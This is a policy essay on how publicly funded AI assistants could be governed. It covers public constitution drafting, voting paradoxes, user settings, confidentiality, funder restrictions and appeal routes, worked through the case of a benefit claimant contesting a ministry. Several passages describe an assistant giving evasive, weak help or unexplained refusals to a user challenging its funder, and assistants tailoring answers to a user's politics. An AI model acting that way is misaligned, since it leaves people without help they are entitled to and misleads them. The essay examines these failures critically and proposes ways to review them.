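In January, *Beyond Preferences* (2026) described a survey of 101 people on two constitutions that algorithms had written. Half said which constitution they would prefer for themselves and which should govern AI for the whole American population. The others rated individual principles. Asking both questions is useful because someone might want blunt answers personally but a more careful assistant for everyone else. The participants only evaluated finished drafts, and their answers were not binding.

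*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a Danish proposal from November, deals more directly with disagreement. It suggests that a national AI constitution should mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision has a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves a question open until someone uses the model, for example when the laws of two countries conflict.

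To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, belong to an identifiable group and concern values rather than facts. The same body would draft all the versions so that the minority's text is as well written as the others. Conscientious objectors could then have their reasons in the document even if every large party opposed them. The record would also show if one group kept losing. But the constitution would leave the developer or operator to decide how the model should answer when a provision is contested, so much of the dispute would remain unresolved.

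Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the body that decides. The result depends mostly on that assumption, and a government that wanted to control the assistant would try to fill those seats. Beltoft and colleagues also ask designers to say openly whether a process only consults the public or gives it binding power. None of the trials above gave the public binding power.

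### Abiri's public constitution

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, wants the public to have the power to choose the assistant's values. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that people will accept the authority of AI systems only if they believe those systems exercise power rightfully. Abiri identifies two obstacles to this. People can't see why a system gave a particular answer, and the system's rules come from outside any political community, usually from a company that claims to write them for all of humanity. Publishing a constitution, as Anthropic does, helps with the first problem by showing the general rules, but it doesn't help with the second because the public had no part in writing them.

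His proposal has four stages. The government would first teach the public about AI, then collect ideas through hearings and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives would draft the text in private, where they can compromise. The public would then ratify the draft, in a referendum or through an elected body. After that, special courts would hear cases, and developers would train later models on the rulings as examples of what the principles mean.

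The constitution would bind private companies as well as the state. Both would have to train every model above a certain size or ability on it, and independent auditors would check the results. A government could fine companies that didn't comply, or protect those that did from some lawsuits.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) explains why a company can't achieve the same thing by appointing its own board. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post and publishes its reasons. This can justify how Meta applies its rules, but not how much power Meta has over public speech.

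Abiri calls his proposal a thought experiment and assumes that a model trained on a constitution will follow it. He also leaves open whether American courts would treat the requirement as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, and whether global companies would refuse to train a separate model for each country.

A more serious danger is that one text would govern every major assistant in the country. A party that controlled the drafting could change the political answers of ChatGPT and all its rivals at once, leaving users no alternative. Applying the constitution only to the publicly funded assistant would be safer, because people who distrusted the result could use another one. The compelled-speech objection would also be weaker, since the government would be setting terms for a service it pays for.

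### When every policy loses to another

Even a fair vote may not produce a clear winner. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three policies for handling questions about a politician's record. Under "refuse", the assistant declines to answer. Under "both sides", it gives each side's arguments without a conclusion. Under "verdict", it says which side it finds more convincing.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
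|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Refuse | Both sides | Verdict |
| Group B | Both sides | Verdict | Refuse |
| Group C | Verdict | Refuse | Both sides |

Group A doesn't trust a machine with politics, while group B wants information. Group C wants a straight answer and would rather hear nothing than an argument it considers false. Some participants in the American study of balanced answers felt much the same.

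Groups A and C would rather the assistant refuse to answer than give both sides. Groups A and B would rather it give both sides than a verdict. Groups B and C would rather it give a verdict than refuse. So whichever policy the country adopts, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result. If people first choose between "refuse" and "both sides", "refuse" wins that vote but then loses to "verdict". If they start with "both sides" against "verdict", "refuse" wins overall. If they start with "verdict" against "refuse", "both sides" wins overall.

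Voting on each policy separately, as Polis users do with statements, replaces this problem with another. If each group approves of its top two policies, each policy has the support of two-thirds of the population. A majority rule would adopt all three, although they contradict each other. If the software recognised the three groups, the scoring method from the Anthropic experiment would reject all three policies, because each has zero approval in one group, which makes the product of the groups' approval rates zero. The developer's existing rule would then stay in place.

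No voting method avoids this kind of trouble entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that the group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two, and that no single person dictates the result.

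Cycles don't always occur, though. The three policies can be placed on a line by how much the assistant would say. If everyone preferred the policies closest to their own ideal point on that line, one policy would beat or tie with each of the others. Group C doesn't fit this pattern because it ranks the middle policy last. Discussion might change some of its members' minds, for example if they learned that an assistant giving both sides could still say plainly when a claim is false.

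### Letting users choose

The three groups could avoid the vote if each user picked a policy. Developers already allow some of this. OpenAI promises customisation within guardrails in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, companies that build on OpenAI's models can adapt them within OpenAI's rules, and users can make changes within the limits set by both. In South Korea, residents will also be able to switch between the three operators. Letting users choose respects disagreement better than any vote and makes it harder for a government to impose one political line on everyone.

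But someone still has to set the common limits, and people disagree about those too. The two requests that OpenAI didn't grant, for tailored political content and erotica, were both about what users may choose. Personal settings also can't resolve questions that affect other people. If one user wants help writing messages to frighten elderly voters, those voters have an interest in whether the assistant helps.

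User choice could also leave people with separate versions of the facts. An assistant may even adapt to a user's politics without being asked. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a researcher discussed abortion with several assistants while presenting different political identities, then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns matched the identity presented in the abortion conversation. These results can change with a new release. Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 differed both in which users they answered and in what they said.

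A public assistant could let users choose its tone, which arguments come first and whether it gives a verdict, while keeping the facts the same for everyone. An independent tester could check this by asking the same factual questions under every setting. Users who choose a conservative assistant should get the same unemployment figure as users who choose a progressive one.

Settings also do little for people who never open them. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful", though it gives no figure for how many users change them. Few instructors in the University of Maryland trial kept the AI tutor's tutoring mode on. Someone who phones SK Telecom's service may never see a settings menu. The assistant could ask callers how it should handle political questions, but that would be strange to ask someone calling about a pension. So the default will determine what many of the least experienced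 users hear, and the public still has to agree on it.

### Dividing the decisions

It makes sense for a publicly funded assistant to use all four procedures, each for different decisions. Parliament could set a few outer limits, require operators to publish their rules and protect board members from dismissal. The board would write the detailed rules and choose the defaults. Users would control the settings that affect only their own conversations.

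Citizens would be most useful on the disputed questions in between. An open online vote would probably attract a small and unrepresentative group, as board elections at electricity cooperatives do. A panel of randomly chosen residents, paid for their time, could include people who have never used a chatbot. The panel should compare real answers, because nearly everyone agrees with a principle such as fairness until two versions of it conflict. Before seeing anyone's preferences, the organisers should announce the order of voting and what will happen if majority preferences form a cycle.

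The panel's decision should bind the board unless the board publishes its reasons for rejecting the decision and puts them to a second panel. The operators could add the new rule to their system prompts the same day and test it for a few months before developers train the next model to follow it.

South Korea could try this soon after the launch, because its three operators' services may well answer political questions differently. An organiser independent of the science ministry could show 150 residents each service's description of President Lee's economic record, unlabelled, and ask them to choose one rule for all three services.

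## Does the assistant serve the citizen or the state, and who hears an appeal?

A resident may want her assistant's help in a dispute with the government that pays for it. Suppose Mina, who has severe arthritis, applies for a disability benefit. The ministry turns her down because its assessor wrote that she can walk 200 metres, although her doctor wrote in a letter that she can walk 20. She asks the public assistant, which the same ministry funds, to help her contest the decision.

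A good assistant would find the deadline, notice the conflict between the two figures and draft an objection that quotes the doctor's letter. A weak answer could do more harm than an outright refusal, which would at least prompt her to look for help elsewhere. If the assistant tells her that assessors follow careful procedures and gives her the ministry's helpline number, she may give up without learning that she had a good case.

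In South Korea, the science ministry pays for AI for All and welfare officials decide on benefits, but both answer to the same president. In a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, 38.6 per cent wanted to use AI for All to find and apply for government support, second only to searching and asking questions, at 68.5 per cent (이구순, 2026, *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시*). Some applications for support will fail, and the applicants will then ask the assistant what to do next.

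The ministry may also use AI to make its decision. A Korean law in force since 28 August gives public bodies a legal basis for doing so, but critics say citizens still lack a clear way to object to the results (이나연, 2026, *공공기관도 AI로 정책 결정*). If the ministry and Mina's assistant used the same model and it misread the doctor's letter, neither side would catch the mistake.

### Paid by the state, loyal to the client

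Governments already pay some professionals to oppose them. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981) involved one of them, Martha Shepard, who worked for an Iowa county defending people too poor to hire a lawyer. While handling Russell Dodson's appeal against a robbery conviction, she decided that his arguments were frivolous and got the state court's permission to withdraw. Dodson sued her for $175,000 under a federal law that prohibits officials from using the state's authority to violate someone's rights.

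The Court held by eight votes to one that Shepard had not used the state's authority. Apart from the source of her pay, her relationship with Dodson was the same as any lawyer's with a client. The county could determine her caseload and the quality of her law library, but it could not direct her professional judgement. The Court contrasted her with the doctors in charge of state hospitals and prison clinics, who must serve the institution and the public as well as their patients.

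AI for All currently looks more like the hospital doctor. Its operators will answer residents' questions and also submit applications through government systems under an agreement with a ministry. A government could make the assistant more like the public defender by requiring loyalty to the user in that agreement. The ministry would still set the budget, but it could not give instructions about individual users or kinds of complaint, and it would keep its own benefit-assessment system separate. But loyalty alone wouldn't guarantee good help. Like a defender with too many cases, an operator with too little computing power might skim a 40-page medical file.

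Shepard's withdrawal is also a good model for a refusal. Iowa's rules required her to notify Dodson in writing and to give the court a brief identifying anything in the record that might support his appeal. The court then decided whether she could withdraw. An assistant that thinks Mina's case is weak could tell her so and still list every fact in her favour.

Because Shepard was independent of the state, Dodson could not sue her as its agent. The Court left open whether he could bring an ordinary malpractice claim. Users of AI for All face a similar problem. According to 서 and 안, the National Assembly's research service found that the state could hardly compensate users directly for harm. If a government leaves the assistant independent, as it should, it must make someone else clearly liable.

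### Who may see the conversation

Mina's conversation would include her diagnosis, her income and perhaps a remark that she can walk further on good days. The ministry could use that remark against her. If she had told a lawyer the same thing, legal privilege would normally keep it private, but chatbot conversations have no such general protection. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that lawyer–client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case.

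Sam Altman has called for a similar privilege for conversations with AI. OpenAI would benefit from one, since it often has to fight demands for its users' chats. The idea is still good for legal and medical questions, because people get poor advice if they hold back embarrassing facts.

Libraries protect their users differently. Nearly every American state has a law that makes library records confidential, and many libraries delete the record of a loan once the book comes back, so they cannot give it to the police. But if an operator deleted Mina's conversation at once, she could not prove what the assistant had told her. The operator could solve this by giving her a digitally signed copy, which would show that nobody had altered the text. It could then delete its own copy after a short period for complaints, unless she asked it to keep the conversation.

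South Korea has not settled most of these questions. In November, the science ministry told the lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom that it was considering a procedure for users to see or obtain the records they need to prove harm (서효빈, 2026, *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진*). Kim wants the law to guarantee this access. The service is also due to detect users' locations, which could help Mina find the nearest welfare office but could also show how often she leaves home. The ministry's publicised plans don't specify how long operators may keep this information or whether a benefits office may ask for it.

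Companies are uncertain too. In a survey of 15 organisations that develop or use AI, six said the rules for keeping and deleting chat records and long-term memory were unclear (최효경, 2026, *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대*). The Korean privacy commission plans to publish guidance on AI agents by the end of the year.

From 9 March 2027, an amended privacy law will let Korean developers use personal data to build AI, under safeguards. They would have to name a person responsible and destroy the data once they no longer needed it (박진영, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*, 2026). The change covers data that developers have neither anonymised nor pseudonymised (박진영, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려*, 2026). It is unclear whether the operators of AI for All could use its conversations in this way, and the ministry should settle this before people begin describing their illnesses to the assistant.

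Agents raise a further problem because they send information to others. *김병필 교수 "AI비서에 '서비스 예약' 요청, 개인정보 전송 동의 아냐"* (박광하, 2026) reports the argument of Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, that asking an assistant to book something is not consent to share personal data. By the same reasoning, Mina's request to check a deadline would not allow the agent to send her medical letter to the ministry. The agent should show her exactly what it plans to send and wait for her approval.

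In Malta, the ordinary terms of the two commercial products matter most. *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지* (최효경, 2026) reports that OpenAI may use ChatGPT Plus conversations to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. The same default probably applies to subscriptions that the government buys, but the agreement is secret, so residents can't check this or find out whether the government receives statistics about their use. The compulsory course could show everyone how to change the setting in a minute or two.

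European data protection law gives Maltese residents a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which would normally include their conversations. But the law can't protect an American company from every American court order. In 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order lasted several months.

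### Whether the assistant may report a user

While preparing her objection, Mina might mention a cleaning job she has not declared to the ministry. The assistant should explain that she has to declare the income and refuse to write a letter that says she has none, but it should not tell the ministry about the job. A lawyer would do much the same, because professional rules forbid helping a client lie to a court or agency but generally protect what the client says about the past.

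If the assistant reported benefit fraud, people would quickly learn not to confide in it, including honest claimants who are unsure whether they have broken a rule and most need a safe place to ask. Some taxpayers would object to paying for an assistant that keeps quiet about fraud, but the ministry can already check tax records.

A public assistant needs an exception to confidentiality for threats to other people. The model rules for American lawyers allow them to break confidence to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which a user appears to be planning to harm others, and may contact the police if the threat is imminent. The law should define the public assistant's exception narrowly, because a vague duty to report "harmful" conversations could easily come to include someone planning a protest outside the benefits office. It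 should also require a person to decide whether to report, and the operator should publish how many reports it makes each year.

### What a funder may forbid

A ministry could protect itself without reading anyone's conversations by making funding conditional on the assistant refusing certain requests. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar condition in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001).

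Congress had paid for legal aid since 1974. In 1996 it barred the organisations it funded from helping clients challenge existing welfare laws. Their lawyers could still argue that an agency had made a factual mistake or misread a law, but not that the law itself violated the Constitution. If that question came up during a case, they had to withdraw.

Under such a rule, an assistant could tell Mina that the assessor should have written 20 metres instead of 200, but not that the walking test itself was unlawful. The case had a real claimant much like Mina, Carmen Velazquez, who said that New York State had unconstitutionally denied her a hearing before cutting off her benefits. Her federally funded lawyer then had to drop her challenge, and she lost the benefits, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez, et al*.

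The Court struck down the restriction by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that a legal aid lawyer speaks for the client and not for the government, which has its own lawyer. The restriction distorted the normal work of lawyers and courts, because a lawyer could not answer a judge who asked whether a law was constitutional. It also protected the government's laws from challenge, and clients who lost their lawyer were unlikely to find another.

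Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that Congress had merely declined to pay for one type of case. He considered the restriction neutral because funded lawyers could not defend welfare laws either. But the government does not rely on legal aid to defend its laws, so that neutrality meant little in practice. Scalia added that the lawyers had to explain why they were withdrawing and could refer clients to someone else. An assistant that cannot help should at least explain why and refer the person elsewhere.

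### Filters in libraries

Two years later, in *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a condition on federal money for libraries. Libraries that took internet discounts or technology grants had to install filters to block obscene images and child pornography, and to protect children from other harmful images. Six of the nine justices found the condition constitutional, though no single opinion had a majority.

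Everyone agreed that the filters sometimes blocked innocent pages. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, said an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn off the filter without explaining why. He accepted that some people would be too embarrassed to ask, but said the Constitution does not guarantee access to information without any risk of embarrassment. Libraries also choose their books by content, and most had never stocked pornography.

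Kennedy's separate opinion relied more heavily on adults being able to have the filter removed. If a library could not remove it promptly, he wrote, an adult affected by the delay could bring a new case. Justice Stephen Breyer thought the burden on adults was small compared with the aim of protecting children. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, said the justices had essentially rewritten the law, which had allowed librarians to lift a block only for research or another lawful purpose.

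A public assistant could do better than a library by letting adults turn off such a filter themselves. But turning it off would not undo refusals the model learned in training.

Rehnquist distinguished libraries from legal aid because a library has no role that sets it against the government. A general-purpose assistant can do both jobs. It does a librarian's work when Mina asks for a book about arthritis, and part of a legal aid lawyer's when she asks it to write an objection to the ministry. A condition that is acceptable for the first request may therefore be unacceptable for the second.

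An American court might still reject Mina's claim because she could get a similar letter from the free version of ChatGPT, whereas Velazquez's lawyer was hard to replace. A government could also argue that the assistant's answers are its own speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let Congress bar doctors in a federally funded family-planning programme from discussing abortion, and later cases explained the decision partly by treating the doctors' advice as government speech.

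The government-speech argument suits a ministry's chatbot that explains the ministry's own rules, but it fits much less well when residents use an assistant to write letters in their own names. The Court has also justified government speech by saying that voters can replace officials whose message they dislike. Voters can't easily do that if each sees only the answers the assistant gives them privately.

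A reasonable rule for any country would let a funder leave out whole types of service, such as image generation or pornography, as long as users know what is missing. It should not let the funder exclude criticism of the government or help with a lawful case against it.

### The European position

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Malta but not South Korea, gives people stronger grounds to challenge such an exclusion. Article 10 protects the right to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities. Any restriction must have a basis in law, serve a permitted aim such as preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society".

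*Kalda v. Estonia* (2016) is the closest case to Mina's. Romeo Kalda, a prisoner in several legal disputes with his prison, wanted to use three official websites with legal information, including the parliament's. Estonia let prisoners use only a few legal databases and refused his request, citing cost and security. The European Court of Human Rights held that states have no general duty to give prisoners internet access. But because Estonia already let prisoners use some legal websites, the Court required good reasons for withholding others, and it found Estonia's reasons insufficient.

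By analogy, a government need not provide an assistant, but once it does, it needs a good reason to stop the assistant from helping with a particular type of legal problem. The analogy is imperfect because Mina, unlike Kalda, can use another chatbot. Even so, it gives European residents an argument that is harder to make under American law, which gives the government wide freedom to decide what to subsidise.

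The Court has also required states to protect public media from capture, finding in *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009) that Moldovan law had failed to protect the public broadcaster from political control. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), it ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites, a service for hosting web pages, to suppress one page. That ruling would make it difficult to defend a filter that blocked every question about complaints against a ministry in order to stop a few abusive ones.

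### Where she could appeal

These rights would not help Mina much unless she had somewhere to complain. The Korean ministry plans to use the terms of service to require operators to receive and investigate complaints and handle compensation. That is a sensible first step, but each company would still be judging complaints about its own assistant.

British broadcasting also has outside review. A viewer who complains to the BBC can go next to its Executive Complaints Unit and then to Ofcom, the outside regulator. The BBC aims to send a first reply within 10 working days and a decision from the unit within 20. Ofcom aims to assess a complaint within 15 working days and finish an investigation within 50. At those targets, a case that goes through every step would take about 19 weeks, not counting the complainant's own time. In South Korea, people whose application for the basic pension fails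 have 90 days (just under 13 weeks) to object.

An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can examine failures that affect many people. In March 2024 Britain's parliamentary ombudsman reported that the pensions ministry had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their pension age was rising. She recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. The government apologised for the delay, but in December it refused to pay. An ombudsman might expose an assistant that routinely discouraged people from appealing, but could not force a ministry to fix it.

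The EU's Digital Services Act created a faster route for social media users. Since 2024, they have been able to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account before an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission.

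People mostly appeal when they think they can win, so that figure doesn't mean platforms get half of all their decisions wrong. Some reversals also have nothing to do with the content, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, rules for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed post. That rule is worth copying, since an operator shouldn't win an appeal because it lost its record of the conversation. But the rulings don't bind the platforms, and the system wasn't designed for an assistant's refusal to answer.

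In judicial review, a court can cancel a public body's unlawful decision. Mina could use it against the ministry, usually after an ordinary appeal. It would be harder to use against SK Telecom or OpenAI, because a court might not treat a private company's chatbot answer as an official decision. A group challenging a written instruction from the ministry to the operators would have a better chance.

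| Route | Time | Power today | What Mina's case would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, then Ofcom | About 19 weeks | Ofcom can require a correction or impose a fine | A copy of the answer and a published rule |
| Ombudsman | Often months or years | Recommendations | Authority over private operators |
| EU out-of-court body | Up to 90 days, or 180 for complex cases | Non-binding rulings | A law that covers refusals, and binding rulings |
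| Judicial review | Often months or years | Can cancel a public body's decision | A link to a public decision, and written reasons |

None of these routes is quick enough to save Mina's appeal if the assistant fails her near the deadline. She needs immediate help, such as a second answer from a different model and the number of a free legal adviser. These routes are better for finding out why the assistant failed and stopping it from failing others.

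### What a reviewer would have to know and do

A reviewer would first need the whole conversation, with the date, the model version, the system prompt and any sources the assistant used. The operator would have to keep the technical details, and Mina's signed copy could contain a reference number for them. The reviewer could then examine the system prompt without publishing the parts that protect against misuse.

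The reviewer would also need a published rule to compare the answer with, such as "The assistant helps users contest decisions by any public body, including those that fund it." Without such a rule, the operator could defend almost any cautious answer as a matter of style. When the assistant refuses, it should name the rule it is applying. A model's explanation of its refusal may be wrong, so the reviewer should check it against the filter's records and the system prompt.

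Weak answers are harder to review because the assistant names no rule when it gives them. The reviewer could change one detail of the request and ask again. If the assistant writes a detailed objection to a private insurer's decision but gives Mina only a helpline number, the difference is good evidence of a problem.

The reviewer should repeat the question several times, because models can answer differently each time. If the assistant fails on 30 per cent of attempts, a single retry would look fine 70 per cent of the time, and the operator could dismiss the complaint as an accident. Ten independent attempts would show at least one failure about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The reviewer should run the same test again after the operator says it has fixed the problem.

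The power to order a fix matters more than the power to correct one letter. But an operator may be unable to fix a failure that comes from the model's training. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (서효빈, 2026) reports a warning from Han Seung-hye, of an association of Korean internet companies, that service providers could become liable for technical features they can't alter. The concern is fair, but an operator can send benefit questions to another model, and each Korean group has several models. The operator's contract with the developer could also require a correction in the next version.

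South Korean proposals contain parts of this system. In September, 12 lawmakers introduced a bill that would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI decisions in public services (김미정, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*). A draft guide for AI agents lists eight things companies should tell users, including what the agent has done and how to object, but a researcher working on it said in November that it was not ready to publish this year (안세준, 2026, *AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?*).

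A user-protection law outlined on 30 November would go further by forbidding companies to distort an AI's answers for their own benefit or a third party's, with fines linked to revenue. Parliament should state that a ministry counts as a third party. Otherwise an operator could claim it was only following its funder's wishes.

### Cost, campaigns and dangerous requests

The system would need to filter cases cheaply. If 5 million people a day each asked four questions and the assistant refused one in 1,000, it would refuse 20,000 requests a day. If users appealed against 1 per cent of those refusals, reviewers would receive 73,000 cases a year. At €95 a case, the fee Appeals Centre Europe has charged platforms, the reviews would cost about €6.9 million a year, which is roughly 12 billion won, or 5 per cent of the budget proposed for AI for All in 2027. If users appealed against 10 per cent,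 the reviews would take almost half of the budget.

An automatic check by a second model could settle most of the obvious mistakes. If it resolved 80 per cent of the cases in the first example, the cost would fall to about 1 per cent of the budget. People should still be able to insist on a human reviewer when a benefit, a home or their health is at stake. The operator should pay the fee when it loses, which would give it a reason to prevent mistakes.

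Organised groups could also flood the system with complaints. Ofcom received more than 57,000 about Piers Morgan's comments on the Duchess of Sussex in March 2021, then a record, but still cleared the broadcaster, ITV. It judged the programme against its code, not by the number of complaints. A reviewer of assistants could do the same by grouping complaints about one rule into a single case and requiring a signed conversation with each complaint. This would also limit the complaints that rival operators, which compete for the same computing budget, might file against each other.

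An assistant loyal to its user should still refuse some requests. If another claimant asks for the home address of the assessor who turned him down, or for help forging a doctor's letter, the assistant should refuse and offer to write an honest objection. It can give a short reason, such as "I can't help find an official's private address". A detailed explanation of a filter against weapons or hacking could help people evade it, so the operator should give the full reason only to the reviewer. The operator should have to show the reviewer what danger it saw, because otherwise a ministry could call its critics dangerous and keep the rule secret.
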